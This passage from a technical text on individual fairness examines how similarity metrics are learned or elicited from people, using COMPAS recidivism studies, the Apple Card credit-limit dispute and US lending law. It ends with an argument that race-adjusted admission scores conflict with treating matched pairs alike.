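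They also prove that a small enough error in the metric has little effect on the loss ratio, but the proof gives no usable margin of error because its bound on that effect grows exponentially with the length of the search. With their settings for Adult, the bound contains a factor of roughly e⁵⁰⁰.

Their condition for ignoring the error altogether is also hard to meet, because the error must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of records in the audit. The error in a metric learned from m examples typically shrinks like 1/√m, so m would have to be much larger than n². With about 9,000 test records, m would have to be far more than 80 million, but Maity and colleagues learned the metric from the test records themselves. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the audit may still be sound even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

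Xue and colleagues give a simpler limit for their own statistic, the increase in average loss that an auditor can cause by swapping people for similar people. If F is the statistic under the metric the auditor uses and F* is the statistic under the correct one, then

|F − F*| ≤ LηD² / √ε.

D is the largest distance between any two records, and ηD² is the largest error in any squared distance. L limits how quickly the loss can change with distance, and ε is the budget for swaps. Suppose D is 1, L is 0.5, η is 0.01 and ε is 0.01. The limit is then 0.05, which is more than the 0.0365 threshold in the COMPAS audit. With a budget of 0.0001, the limit rises to 0.5, the largest difference in loss that L and D allow between any two people. A smaller budget raises the limit because the same error in a distance is larger relative to the budget.

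The limit does not cover the zero/infinity metric, partly because that metric includes infinite distances. Xue and colleagues also assume that the loss changes by at most L times the distance, so two people at distance zero must have the same loss. A model that is right about one record in a matched pair and wrong about the other breaks this assumption, and the COMPAS audit is meant to find such pairs.

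An auditor using the zero/infinity metric can leave out a whole feature that should have been sensitive, but cannot get a direction slightly wrong. Leaving out a feature puts some pairs at infinite distance when they belong at zero, which can change the result abruptly. In the Adult data, projection treats everyone consistently if only gender and race are sensitive, but fails for at least 13.2% of people if the spouse entry is sensitive too. An auditor who is unsure about a feature can run the audit both ways and publish both figures.

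## Recidivism judgements: asking people who is similar

A regression can measure how closely working hours correlate with gender, but someone must decide whether the metric should count hours. Some researchers ask other people to make such decisions and build the metric from their answers. Several have used the COMPAS data on Florida defendants, whose records Xue and colleagues compared in matched pairs. The studies that collected judgements asked for different kinds, which affects what each metric measures.

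### Learning a metric from risk ratings

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury. They showed each participant the demographic details and criminal histories of the same 200 defendants. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how likely each defendant was to commit another crime within two years. They also said whether they would grant bail and how confident they were. The survey took about 71 minutes on average. The researchers dropped people who failed attention checks or finished in under 45 minutes, which left 20 participants.

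Participants rated defendants but were not asked how similar any two were. Wang and colleagues assumed that the ratings reflect an underlying metric, so that a participant who gives two defendants the same rating sees them as similar. They chose ratings partly because institutions often have records of past judgements but rarely of direct comparisons.

They tested three learning methods, all of which produce a Mahalanobis distance:

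d(x, x′) = √( (x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′) ).

The matrix M contains a weight for each feature and each pair of features. Large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN) chooses the weights so that defendants with the same rating end up close together and those with different ratings stay out of their neighbourhood. Mahalanobis metric for clustering (MMC) moves defendants with different ratings apart while keeping those with the same rating close. Both methods ignore the order of the ratings, so a 2 is as different from a 3 as from a 5. Least squared-residual metric learning (LSML) uses the order, so if three defendants have ratings of 2, 3 and 5, it favours weights that place the first closer to the second than to the third.

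The researchers trained each method on 140 defendants, tested it on the other 60, and repeated this ten times. The learned metrics were only slightly better than ordinary distance at predicting a defendant's rating from the five nearest neighbours, but clearly better at identifying which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third defendant's.

Wang and colleagues also applied LSML to COMPAS's own ten-point scores. Ordinary distance got 31% to 40% of the three-way comparisons wrong, depending on how far apart the scores had to be, and the best learned metric got 29% to 38% wrong. The improvement was only two to five percentage points, and the reported spread in the results was about three to six points, although Wang and colleagues describe the margin as large.

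A more basic problem is that the participants were predicting crime, not judging fairness. They earned ten cents for each bail decision that matched the defendant's recorded behaviour and lost ten cents for each that did not. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) explains that if similarity means similarity in the outcome the model predicts, fairness can never conflict with prediction, although a society may want it to, for example to correct for past discrimination. A metric learned from risk ratings has this limitation. If the participants and the model overestimate the risk of the same defendants, the model's scores will count as fair under the metric.

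The ratings also leave out part of the decision. Participants granted bail to 43.1% of the defendants they considered likely to reoffend, but individual participants' rates ranged from 0% to 95.6%. So two people can agree about a defendant's risk and still disagree about whether to grant bail.

### Asking whether two defendants deserve the same treatment

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, asked about fairness directly. They showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants and asked whether the two people in each pair should get the same prediction. The students saw race, sex, age and criminal history, but not whether the person had reoffended, and were not told what fairness meant. A student could ignore race, or could discount a Black defendant's record because police arrest Black people more readily. Discounting the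 record would mean rejecting the zero-distance condition for race.

For each student, the researchers looked for the most accurate model that satisfied the student's answers. The error rate was 32% without a fairness requirement and rose to about 50% with the most demanding answers. Some students' answers reduced accuracy only slightly, but the model could satisfy other students' answers only by mixing more and more random guesses into its predictions.

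Enforcing the answers of students who wanted equal treatment for more pairs generally caused more errors, but the number of pairs explained only part of the variation. Among students who had chosen about 16 pairs, error rates still differed by nearly eight percentage points at an intermediate level of enforcement. Some of that difference may be luck, since the pairs were random and one student could have received harder pairs than another with the same views. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people's answers differ in how much they reduce accuracy than that people disagree about the same defendants.

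The students' answers produced 1,432 constraints. A model could reach the lowest possible error rate while violating about 25% of them, and Jung and colleagues conclude that roughly this share accounts for all the conflict with accuracy. Those answers may reflect real conflicts between fairness and accuracy rather than mistakes. The researchers warn against using the results to change policy, since the students were not people whom COMPAS affects, and suggest asking inmates instead.

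### Building a metric from comparisons

Ilvento proposes a more systematic way to question people. Her method relies on an arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the field, has no explicit biases and answers honestly. The arbiter doesn't have to explain or write down a metric. The arbiter mostly judges which of two people is closer to a third, and sometimes gives a distance as a number. Ilvento expects the numerical questions to be much harder to answer consistently, so she tries to use as few as possible.

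The method first picks one person as a representative, r. Using comparisons alone, it sorts everyone else by distance from r. It then asks for the numerical distances at the two ends of the list. If these differ by more than a small error α, it splits the list in half and repeats the process on each half. Once the ends of a section are close enough, everyone in that section gets the smaller distance. The estimated distance between any two people x and y is then

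dᵣ(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

This cannot exceed the arbiter's own distance, apart from the rounding error α. By the triangle inequality, d(r, x) is at most d(r, y) + d(x, y), so d(r, x) − d(r, y) is at most d(x, y). The same holds with x and y swapped.

Suppose an arbiter compares four defendants, A, B, C and D. With A as the representative, the arbiter says that B is closest to A, followed by C and then D. The distances from A are 0.2 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.6 for D. The method can then repeat this with C as the representative and keep the larger estimate for each pair, which is safe because neither estimate exceeds the true distance. The table assumes no rounding.

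| Pair | Arbiter's distance | Estimate from A | Estimate from C | Larger estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B and D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C and D | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With A as the only representative, C and D seem almost identical because they are about equally far from A. The estimates place C closer to D than to B, although the arbiter would say the opposite. Ilvento acknowledges that her method can reverse comparisons in this way. Adding C as a representative corrects the error, and only the distance between B and D remains too small.

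Underestimates of distance prevent false certificates but can lead to false accusations. If a model gave C a score of 0.8 and D a score of 0.4, the gap of 0.4 would exceed the distance estimated from A but not the arbiter's distance of 0.7. Before reporting a violation, the auditor should ask the arbiter about that pair directly.

The method also takes a lot of work, because sorting 1,000 defendants requires up to about 10,000 comparisons for each representative. Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues spent about 21 seconds on each defendant. If each comparison took that long, an arbiter would need up to about 59 hours for one representative. Ilvento therefore suggests questioning the arbiter about a sample and training models to predict whether a new person falls within a given distance of each representative. The guarantee against overestimates then holds only with high probability,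 and only if the models can learn the arbiter's judgements.

### Allowing for mistakes

Ilvento's main method requires perfectly consistent answers. She also describes a version in which the arbiter can call a comparison too close to decide and give slightly wrong numbers. Olson and colleagues go further by using only comparisons and allowing the experts to make mistakes. Their model assumes that experts judge x closer to z than to y with probability

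1 / (1 + e^(d(x, z)² − d(x, y)²)).

If the squared distances are 1 to z and 2 to y, the expert correctly chooses z about 73% of the time. If they are 1 and 1.1, the expert does so only 52% of the time, so answers to close comparisons are almost random. Olson and colleagues prove that their estimate of the metric approaches the true metric as the sample grows.

The proof assumes that the experts answer a fixed share of all possible comparisons. For 1,000 people, even 1% would be about ten million questions. The model also treats every mistake as random variation around one true Mahalanobis distance. It can average out careless errors, but if most experts share a prejudice, it will learn that prejudice as part of the metric.

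### Auditors who only point out unfair pairs

Some methods don't require anyone to write down the metric. Gillen and colleagues imagine a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but cannot write a formula for it. In each round, a system assigns a probability to each person in a small group, such as loan applicants. The regulator then lists every pair that the system treated too differently, without saying by how much. The system uses this feedback to improve its later decisions.

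Gillen and colleagues assume that the regulator's judgements follow an unknown Mahalanobis distance. With k people per round and d features, the number of rounds with violations larger than ε is then at most proportional to

k²d² log(d/ε),

however long the system runs.

Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2022), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, doubt that people's judgements follow such a simple formula or even satisfy the triangle inequality. In their version, the auditor points out only one unfair pair per round, and the auditor's idea of similarity can change over time. Under these weaker assumptions, the number of violations can now keep growing, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. A system that runs 100 times as long may produce about ten times as many violations, though fewer per round.

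With these methods, the auditor doesn't have to give numbers, but somebody still has to review each group of decisions, and the system learns partly by treating real people unfairly. Both methods compare only people in the same round, so a defendant could get a worse score than a similar defendant from the previous week without either method counting a violation. An unwritten metric is also harder for outsiders to challenge. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to be public, and an auditor who works this way could at least publish the pairs and the reasons for each objection.

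### Comparing people from different groups

An arbiter may find it easier to compare two people from similar backgrounds than two from different ones. Tsepenekas, Brugere and colleagues start from this idea in *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2023). They assume the distances within each group are already known and ask experts only about pairs from different groups.

The method samples people from both groups and asks an expert for the distances between them. To compare a new person x from one group with a new person y from the other, it finds the closest sampled person to each, x′ and y′, and uses the expert's distance between those two. If the distances between groups satisfy a version of the triangle inequality, the error is at most

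d(x, x′) + d(y, y′).

For example, suppose the expert puts x′ and y′ 0.15 apart, x is 0.02 from x′, and y is 0.03 from y′. The true distance between x and y must then be between 0.10 and 0.20, so the expert doesn't have to judge every new pair.

The method works badly for unusual people, who may have no close match in the sample. Tsepenekas and colleagues prove that any method using a limited sample has this problem. They expect such people to be rare, and their experiments support this. But a defendant with an unusual history may be the one who most needs an individual comparison. The method also assumes that the expert's answers are correct, so it cannot detect an expert who consistently underrates one group.

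### How much people agree

Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, measured how much people agree about which defendants in the COMPAS data are similar. Ten people judged whether a risk tool should treat the two defendants in a pair similarly, using 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, their agreement was 0.549 for the Black pairs and 0.512 for the white pairs. That is enough to fit a metric to the majority's answers, but the group is far from being the single consistent arbiter in Ilvento's main method.

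Shah then asked 30 Black and 30 white respondents how large a difference in risk scores they would accept between similar defendants. The median was 0.039 among Black respondents and 0.063 among white respondents, but the study doesn't establish that the two populations differ. By a second measure, the middle half of responses ranged from 0.020 to 0.100 among Black respondents and from 0.035 to 0.178 among white respondents, so the spread within each group was larger than the gap between the medians. Each group also judged only defendants of its own race, so any difference could come from the defendants rather than the respondents.

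Because every pair contained two defendants of the same race, the resulting standard does not limit differences between races. Shah points out that a model could satisfy such rules by scoring everyone in one group 0 and everyone in the other 1. A matched-pair audit would detect this, so an auditor who uses such a metric should keep the zero-distance condition as a separate requirement.

People can also disagree with a metric that seems sensible. Nguyen and colleagues designed their survey to measure this disagreement. Participants judge whether it is fair to make very different predictions for defendants whom a similarity function rates as highly similar. The more often they say it is fair, the worse the function matches their views. They may think that the function left out something relevant, or that similar defendants don't always need similar predictions.

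Ilvento's guarantee can fail if the arbiter's answers are inconsistent. Suppose the arbiter puts B at 0.2 from A and C at 0.5 from A, but would put B and C 0.1 apart if asked. These answers violate the triangle inequality, and the method estimates the distance between B and C as 0.3. It could therefore certify a gap in treatment three times as large as the arbiter would allow.

Language models could answer many more questions than people can, but their answers may also be inconsistent, as in the résumé audits. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tests models on real court cases and measures this inconsistency separately from bias. An auditor could reduce random variation by asking each question several times, but repetition would not remove a bias. The study tests how models judge cases, so it doesn't show how well they would do as arbiters of similarity.

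### Whose judgement counts

The participants in these studies were former jurors, students and online survey workers, and the samples were small. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) reports that experiments with human participants typically need hundreds of people to reach statistical significance, and that online experiments at one leading conference averaged 224 participants. Wang and colleagues collected 4,000 risk ratings from 20 people, which is a reasonable amount of data about those people but weak evidence of what other jurors think.

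*Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) replaces the single auditor with a panel, because people may accept a representative panel more readily than any one person. A pair counts as a violation if at least a share γ of the panel objects. Suppose five auditors judge the distance between two defendants to be 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and the model's scores for the defendants differ by 0.15. The three auditors whose distances are below 0.15 object, so the pair is a violation under majority rule but not if the panel must be unanimous.

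Letting any single auditor object has the same effect as using the smallest of the five distances, while requiring all five to object has the same effect as using the largest. Ilvento suggests taking the smallest when arbiters disagree slightly. When they disagree seriously, this rule gives one person a great deal of power, since an arbiter who considered all defendants alike could force the model to give everyone the same score. Ilvento recommends discussion in such cases, because the arbiters may have different expertise or society may have no shared view. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) allows a wider range of rules for combining judgements. Someone still has to choose the rule and the panel, and Ilvento leaves open whether historically disadvantaged groups should appoint some of the arbiters.

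### Whether prejudice enters the metric

Ilvento assumes that her arbiter has no explicit biases but accepts that implicit ones may affect the answers. She suggests asking arbiters whether a sensitive attribute should matter to a particular judgement. If they say no, other arbiters can make the same judgement with that attribute removed or changed. In this matched-pair test of the arbiters, a change in the answers would suggest that the attribute had influenced them.

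Like a matched-pair audit of a model, the test misses bias that enters through arrest records. If arbiters treat every arrest as evidence of conduct, they will place a heavily policed Black defendant far from a white defendant who behaved the same way but had fewer arrests. The metric will then allow very different scores for the two, even if it gives race no weight.

Hiding race from the arbiters does not solve this. Shah left race off the defendants' profiles, although the task heading still identified the group. Jung and colleagues showed race, which let students correct for unequal policing or act on prejudice. We can't tell which they did from their yes/no answers. An auditor who shows race should therefore ask for reasons, at least for the pairs where changing race changes the answer.

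## Apple Card: whether spouses who share finances are similar applicants

In the Apple Card dispute, the applicants themselves judged who was similar, whereas the COMPAS studies relied on outsiders. In November 2019, customers complained that the bank behind the card had offered wives far less credit than their husbands, although the couples shared their money. New York's financial regulator investigated and concluded that sharing money does not make two people similar borrowers. Nobody defended using sex to set a credit limit, so the disagreement was about which other features should count.

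### The complaints

Apple launched the card in August 2019 with Goldman Sachs, which set the credit policy and decided each application. On November 7 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where most of what either spouse earns during the marriage belongs to both. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, replied that his limit was 10 times his wife's. "We have no separate bank or credit card accounts or any separate assets," he wrote, as quoted by PaymentsJournal.

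According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the bank reviewed both couples' files again and, within days, raised the women's limits to match their husbands'. The report doesn't state whether the bank did this because the original gaps were hard to defend or because it wanted to end the bad publicity.

Many cards let the account holder add a spouse as an authorised user, who can spend on the account without a credit check. Apple Card did not, so husbands and wives who both wanted to use it had to apply separately. This made them more likely to compare their limits.

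### What the department examined

The department reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It looked for disparate treatment (the intentional use of an attribute such as sex) and disparate impact (unequal effects of a neutral rule on protected groups). It found no violation of either kind. Men and women with "equivalent credit characteristics" had similar results.

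To compare applicants, the department used regression analysis, but it did not publish the variables or the results. A simple regression of this kind would be

limit = a + b × (credit score) + c × (income) + g × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man),

where g is the average gap between women and men with the same score and income. Suppose that each point of credit score adds $100 to the limit, that men and women have the same incomes, and that women's scores are 20 points lower on average. Women's limits are then $2,000 lower on average. The regression above attributes the whole gap to credit scores and gives g = 0. If the analyst leaves out credit scores, g becomes −$2,000. The choice of variables therefore decides who counts as similar, just as a similarity metric does, and without the list of variables nobody outside the department can check that choice.

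Even if g is zero, unequal treatment in opposite directions may have cancelled out, as it did in the employers' contact rates for men and women. The couple who started the dispute were also probably not in the data, because they lived in a community property state and New York is not one.

The department also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. The bank cited their credit scores, debts, income, missed payments, how much of their available credit they were using, and other parts of their credit history. The department accepted all of these as lawful and found the decisions consistent with the bank's policy. However, almost any two people differ in at least one of these features. To justify a large gap between two credit limits, the bank would also have to show that the differences were large enough, and the department's report gives no figures for that.

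### Why spouses did not count as similar

The department called it a common misconception that spouses who share finances are entitled to equal credit terms. The couples who complained typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Lenders treat a history of repaying several kinds of loan on time as evidence that a person will manage new credit well. Someone with one card may therefore get a lower limit even if they have always paid it in full.

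Income may explain less of the gap than the couples assumed. The application asked for all sources of income, including a spouse's, so both spouses could have reported the same amount. Their credit records could still have been very different.

One reason to assess spouses separately is historical. Before Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, lenders typically refused women credit of their own without a male co-signer. Today, eCFR's *§ 1002.7 Rules concerning extensions of credit* bars lenders from refusing a creditworthy applicant an individual account because of sex or marital status. Individual assessment also keeps a husband's missed payments from counting against a wife with a good record.

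But a credit record can reflect whose name is on the paperwork more than who pays. If a couple pays the mortgage from a joint account and only the husband signed the loan, only his record improves. The department warned couples about this, and also warned that an authorised user may end up liable for the account's debts, for example in a divorce, while building a weaker credit history than the account holder. A wife can therefore share the risk of a debt without getting equal credit for repaying it. This is a good reason to give shared payments some weight, but a weaker reason to treat the spouses as identical, because a joint account doesn't show a lender which of them would pay a new card on time.

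### Two metrics for one couple

Neither side wrote down a similarity metric, but each implied one. The complainants compared household finances, and the bank compared individual credit records. With invented scales, the two metrics might be

household: d(x, y) = |I(x) − I(y)| / 200,000 + |A(x) − A(y)| / 1,000,000

credit record: d(x, y) = |I(x) − I(y)| / 200,000 + |S(x) − S(y)| / 200 + |N(x) − N(y)| / 20.

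I is household income and A is household assets minus debts, both in dollars. S is the applicant's credit score, and N is the number of credit accounts in the applicant's own name. Neither formula includes sex, so both satisfy the zero-distance condition.

A credit limit is an amount of money rather than a probability, so the difference in treatment needs a new formula too. One option is the gap between the two limits divided by the larger one:

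D = |L(x) − L(y)| / max(L(x), L(y)).

Suppose Anna and Ben are married, with a household income of $180,000 and net assets of $400,000. Ben has a credit score of 790 and eight accounts, while Anna has a score of 710 and two. David is single and has the same income, score and number of accounts as Anna, but net assets of $50,000. The table applies the original definition, under which D may not exceed the distance.

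| Pair | Limits | Difference in treatment | Household distance | Credit-record distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Anna | $15,000 and $6,000 | 0.60 | 0 (fails) | 0.70 (passes) |
| Ben and Anna, with a larger gap | $20,000 and $1,000 | 0.95 | 0 (fails) | 0.70 (fails) |
| David and Anna | $9,000 and $6,000 | 0.33 | 0.35 (passes) | 0 (fails) |

Limits of $15,000 and $6,000 are unfair to Anna if similarity is based on household finances, but acceptable if it is based on credit records. A 20-fold gap, like the one Hansson reported, is unfair under both metrics. A bank can therefore be right that credit history matters and still give it too much weight. The same 20-fold gap would be acceptable if the metric's scale allowed larger differences in limits, so the department's acceptance of a list of features doesn't settle whether any particular gap was fair.

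Of all the pairs, David and Anna's case looks most like sex discrimination, because they have the same income and credit record but he gets more credit. The household metric doesn't flag this because their assets differ, even though his are lower.

A matched-pair audit would add little here. The department found that the bank had a programme to keep prohibited characteristics out of its model. If the programme worked, the model did not use applicants' sex and would have passed the audit regardless of the credit limits it gave wives.

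### Comparators and situation testing

A court hearing a discrimination claim often asks how the decision-maker treated a comparator, someone in a relevantly similar situation who does not share the complainant's sensitive attribute. If the court considers credit records relevant, Ben is a poor comparator for Anna and David is a good one. In a matched-pair audit, the altered record serves as an artificial comparator.

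European Union law has a similar requirement. *From Laws to Algorithms* (Iritie and Lenders, 2024) explains that courts compare the proportion of favourable decisions in each group, but the people compared must be in similar situations. A difference may be justified if it serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. Predicting repayment is an obvious aim for a lender, but Anna could argue that giving so much weight to whose name is on the mortgage is disproportionate.

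Situation testing produces evidence of this kind by comparing pairs of similar people who differ only in a sensitive attribute. In one form, the correspondence study, researchers send employers applications from invented people. Inventing applicants is harder in lending because a bank checks each person's credit file. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini instead look for comparable people among those who have already applied.

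Their method starts with a rejected applicant from the protected group. The auditor chooses the legally relevant features and a distance based on them, then finds the k most similar applicants in the protected group and the k most similar outside it. If the approval rates of the two sets differ by more than a chosen threshold, the method flags the decision as possible discrimination.

Suppose a lender rejects Elena, and the auditor sets k at 4 and the threshold at 30 percentage points.

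| Neighbour | Woman's distance from Elena | Decision | Man's distance from Elena | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.05 | approved | 0.05 | approved |
| Second | 0.05 | rejected | 0.10 | rejected |
| Third | 0.10 | rejected | 0.70 | approved |
| Fourth | 0.15 | rejected | 0.80 | approved |

The lender approved one of the four women (25%) and three of the four men (75%). This 50-point gap is above the threshold, so the method flags Elena's rejection.

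Two of those men are not much like Elena, however. They are in the comparison only because the method needed four men and had no closer ones. Iritie and Lenders criticise nearest-neighbour methods for this and replace the fixed number with a maximum distance m. They measure how far each person in the data is from their nearest neighbour, take the lower and upper quartiles of those distances, Q₁ and Q₃, and set

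m = Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁).

If the quartiles are 0.05 and 0.10, m is 0.175. This excludes the two distant men and leaves one approval and one rejection among the men. If nobody else is within that distance of Elena, the gap falls to 25 points and the method no longer flags her case.

Iritie and Lenders also replace the threshold with a test of statistical significance. Their main test requires at least five approvals and five rejections in each group, and a simpler fallback requires at least ten men. Elena would get no score. These minimums are sensibly cautious, but applicants with unusual records have few close neighbours, so they will often get no score either.

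The rule for m, like dividing by standard deviations, has the weakness of making similarity depend on who else applies. A lender with fewer or more varied applicants would get a larger m.

The auditor must also decide how much each feature counts. Iritie and Lenders adapt a method by Lenders and Calders that learns the weights from past decisions. Within each group, it looks for weights that bring people with the same decision closer together and move people with different decisions apart. A feature that is related to the decisions only through the sensitive attribute, such as the postal code in their example, should get a weight of zero.

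This would remove some proxies, but it would not help Anna. If a bank relies on individual credit history in its decisions about both men and women, the method will give credit history a large weight. Because the weights reflect what the bank has treated as relevant, an auditor who uses the method adopts much of the bank's view of who is similar. *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, by Alvarez and Ruggieri, extends situation testing with a causal model, which is used to estimate what the decision would have been if the complainant had had a different protected status.

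### Which features US law lets a lender count

Lenders in the United States can't choose their features freely. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applies the Equal Credit Opportunity Act through Regulation B. CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* lets a lender consider any information as long as the lender doesn't use it to discriminate on a prohibited basis, and adds rules for particular features.

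| Feature | What a lender may do |
|---|---|
| Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex | May not consider them, with limited exceptions |
| Marital status | Must judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards, but may check whether a spouse has rights over the collateral |
| Age | May use it in a statistically sound scoring system, but not against applicants aged 62 or over |
| Likelihood of having children | May not make assumptions or use group statistics about it |
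| Income | May consider its amount and likely continuance, but may not discount it because it comes from part-time work or a pension |
| Public assistance | May consider how long the payments will last, but may not penalise applicants simply for receiving them |
| Immigration status | May consider it |
| Credit history | May consider it, but must then include accounts that both spouses may use or are both liable for |

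An auditor following these rules can't always use the zero-distance condition. The rules allow a scoring system to give a 70-year-old more points than an otherwise identical 40-year-old, but not fewer. As with the one-way judgements about online comments, no similarity metric can express this. The FairProof experiments also treated foreign-worker status as sensitive, but the rules allow a US lender to distinguish a permanent resident from a student on a temporary visa.

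The rule on credit history brings the bank's metric closer to the complainants'. A lender that uses credit history must count accounts the spouses share. If the applicant asks, it must also consider accounts in her spouse's name that she can show accurately reflect her own creditworthiness. Suppose Anna does this for six of Ben's accounts. Both then have eight accounts, and the credit-record distance between them falls from 0.70 to 0.40, even if her score stays the same. The 0.60 difference in treatment is now larger than the distance between them, so it fails the audit even under the bank's own kind of metric.

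Spouses therefore have no right to equal limits, but a wife has a right to have the lender consider some of her husband's record. The New York report does not discuss this provision, which bears directly on the complaints. The provision helps only applicants who know about it and ask. The department also notes that federal law requires lenders to explain only refusals, so a woman approved with a low limit might never learn that the missing accounts were the reason.

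Lenders can also use data from outside the usual credit record. Goldman Sachs briefly reconsidered some applicants with little or no credit history if they let Apple share data on their past purchases of Apple devices and their payment methods. Those it approved got limits of up to $2,500. The bank ended the programme after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

### Neutral rules with unequal effects

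Lawful features can carry past discrimination into new decisions, as the department noted about credit history. In 2012 Wells Fargo settled with the federal government after an investigation found that it had steered Black and Latino borrowers into subprime mortgages while offering better loans to similarly qualified white borrowers. Even among similar borrowers, those with subprime loans are more likely to default. Two people who were equally creditworthy when they applied could therefore have different credit records later because of race. A matched-pair audit would not detect this, just as it would not detect the effect of unequal policing on arrest records.

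For decades, Regulation B provided a way to challenge such effects through its "effects test", another name for disparate-impact liability. A lender could break the law through a neutral practice that had a discriminatory effect and no adequate justification, even without intending to discriminate. The department applied this standard to Apple Card and also looked for intentional discrimination.

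The CFPB removed the test in April 2026. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain attributes and contains no language about effects, unlike other civil rights laws under which the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims. Opponents dispute this reading and point to the Act's history, including a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies "are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Supreme Court has not decided whether this Act allows disparate-impact claims, though it accepted them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

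The CFPB also worries that liability for unequal effects encourages lenders to consider race or sex when designing their policies. The COMPAS audit gives this concern some support, since reweighting narrowed the gaps between groups partly by weighting race heavily. But a lender can often reduce an unequal effect without treating matched pairs differently, for example by dropping a feature that adds little to its predictions.

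The amended rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations had sued in Washington in May, but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The court's schedule runs until January 12, 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second lawsuit, which the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed on October 29. Lenders must follow the amended rule unless a court sets it aside.

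The new rule still prohibits a lender from designing or applying a neutral criterion as a proxy with the intention of helping or harming people because of a protected characteristic. A lender that chooses postcodes in order to exclude Black applicants therefore breaks the law. If it uses the same postcodes only because they help predict repayment, the CFPB holds that the Act does not prohibit the practice, however unequal the effect.

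The new rule also bars for-profit lenders from making race, colour, national origin or sex a condition of eligibility for special credit programmes. Lenders could previously set such conditions in programmes for a disadvantaged group, so a matched pair of applicants who differed only in race could lawfully get different decisions.

Both changes bring the federal rule closer to the zero-distance condition and make a matched-pair violation more important as legal evidence. If changing only an applicant's sex changes the credit limit, the auditor has strong evidence of the kind of discrimination the CFPB still recognises. A finding that credit history puts women at a disadvantage supports a much weaker federal claim than it did in 2021, unless the lender intended that result. It could still support a claim under a state law that covers unequal effects, or lead a lender to change its policy voluntarily.

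## University admissions: whether race may change what counts as similar

Some people argue that race should affect which university applicants count as similar, whereas nobody in the Apple Card dispute argued this about sex. Some US admissions offices have added points to the scores of students from disadvantaged groups on the SAT, an entrance test scored from 400 to 1600. Dwork and colleagues mention this practice as an example of how people might deliberately adjust a metric, and their definition works the same way whether or not the adjustment is justified. Fleisher's reasons for adjusting Black applicants' scores are that the test may be biased against them and that they typically have less access to test preparation. In his example, a Black applicant who scored 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant who scored 1400.

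### Why adjusted scores conflict with the zero-distance condition

Suppose a college adds 50 points to Black applicants' scores. A Black applicant with 1200 then counts as equal to a white applicant with 1250. Under the zero-distance condition, the same Black applicant also counts as equal to a white applicant with 1200 and an otherwise identical record. Write B1200 for the Black applicant and W1200 and W1250 for the white ones. By the triangle inequality,

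d(W1200, W1250) ≤ d(W1200, B1200) + d(B1200, W1250) = 0 + 0.

The college must therefore treat the two white applicants alike, although one scored 50 points higher. The same argument applies to white applicants with 1250 and 1300, then 1300 and 1350, and so on. After eight steps, a white applicant with 1200 must have the same chance of admission as one with 1600.

These steps skip scores such as 1210. But if the college never gives an applicant with a higher score a lower chance of admission, the chance at 1210 must lie between the chances at 1200 and 1250. Those two are equal, so the chance at 1210 is the same. The only policy left is to give every applicant the same chance.

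Dropping the triangle inequality from the metric doesn't help, because the college must still treat W1200 like B1200 and B1200 like W1250.

Fleisher asks only that the distance between his two applicants be small, which weakens the result but doesn't remove it. If the distance between B1200 and W1250 is 0.02, then the distance between white applicants whose scores differ by 50 points can be at most 0.02 too. There are eight 50-point steps from 1200 to 1600, so the distance between white applicants with those scores can be at most 0.16. A college that gave white applicants with 1200 a 30% chance of admission could give those with 1600 at most 46%.

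The conflict is not special to test scores. Let (a, x) be a record with race a and other features x, and let (b, y) be a second record. Change the races to any other values, a′ and b′. By the triangle inequality,

d((a, x), (b, y)) ≤ d((a, x), (a′, x)) + d((a′, x), (b′, y)) + d((b′, y), (b, y)).

The first and last terms on the right are distances within matched pairs, so they are zero. This leaves

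d((a, x), (b, y)) ≤ d((a′, x), (b′, y)).

Starting from the altered records gives the reverse inequality, so the two distances are equal. The metric therefore gives the same distances whatever anyone's race is.

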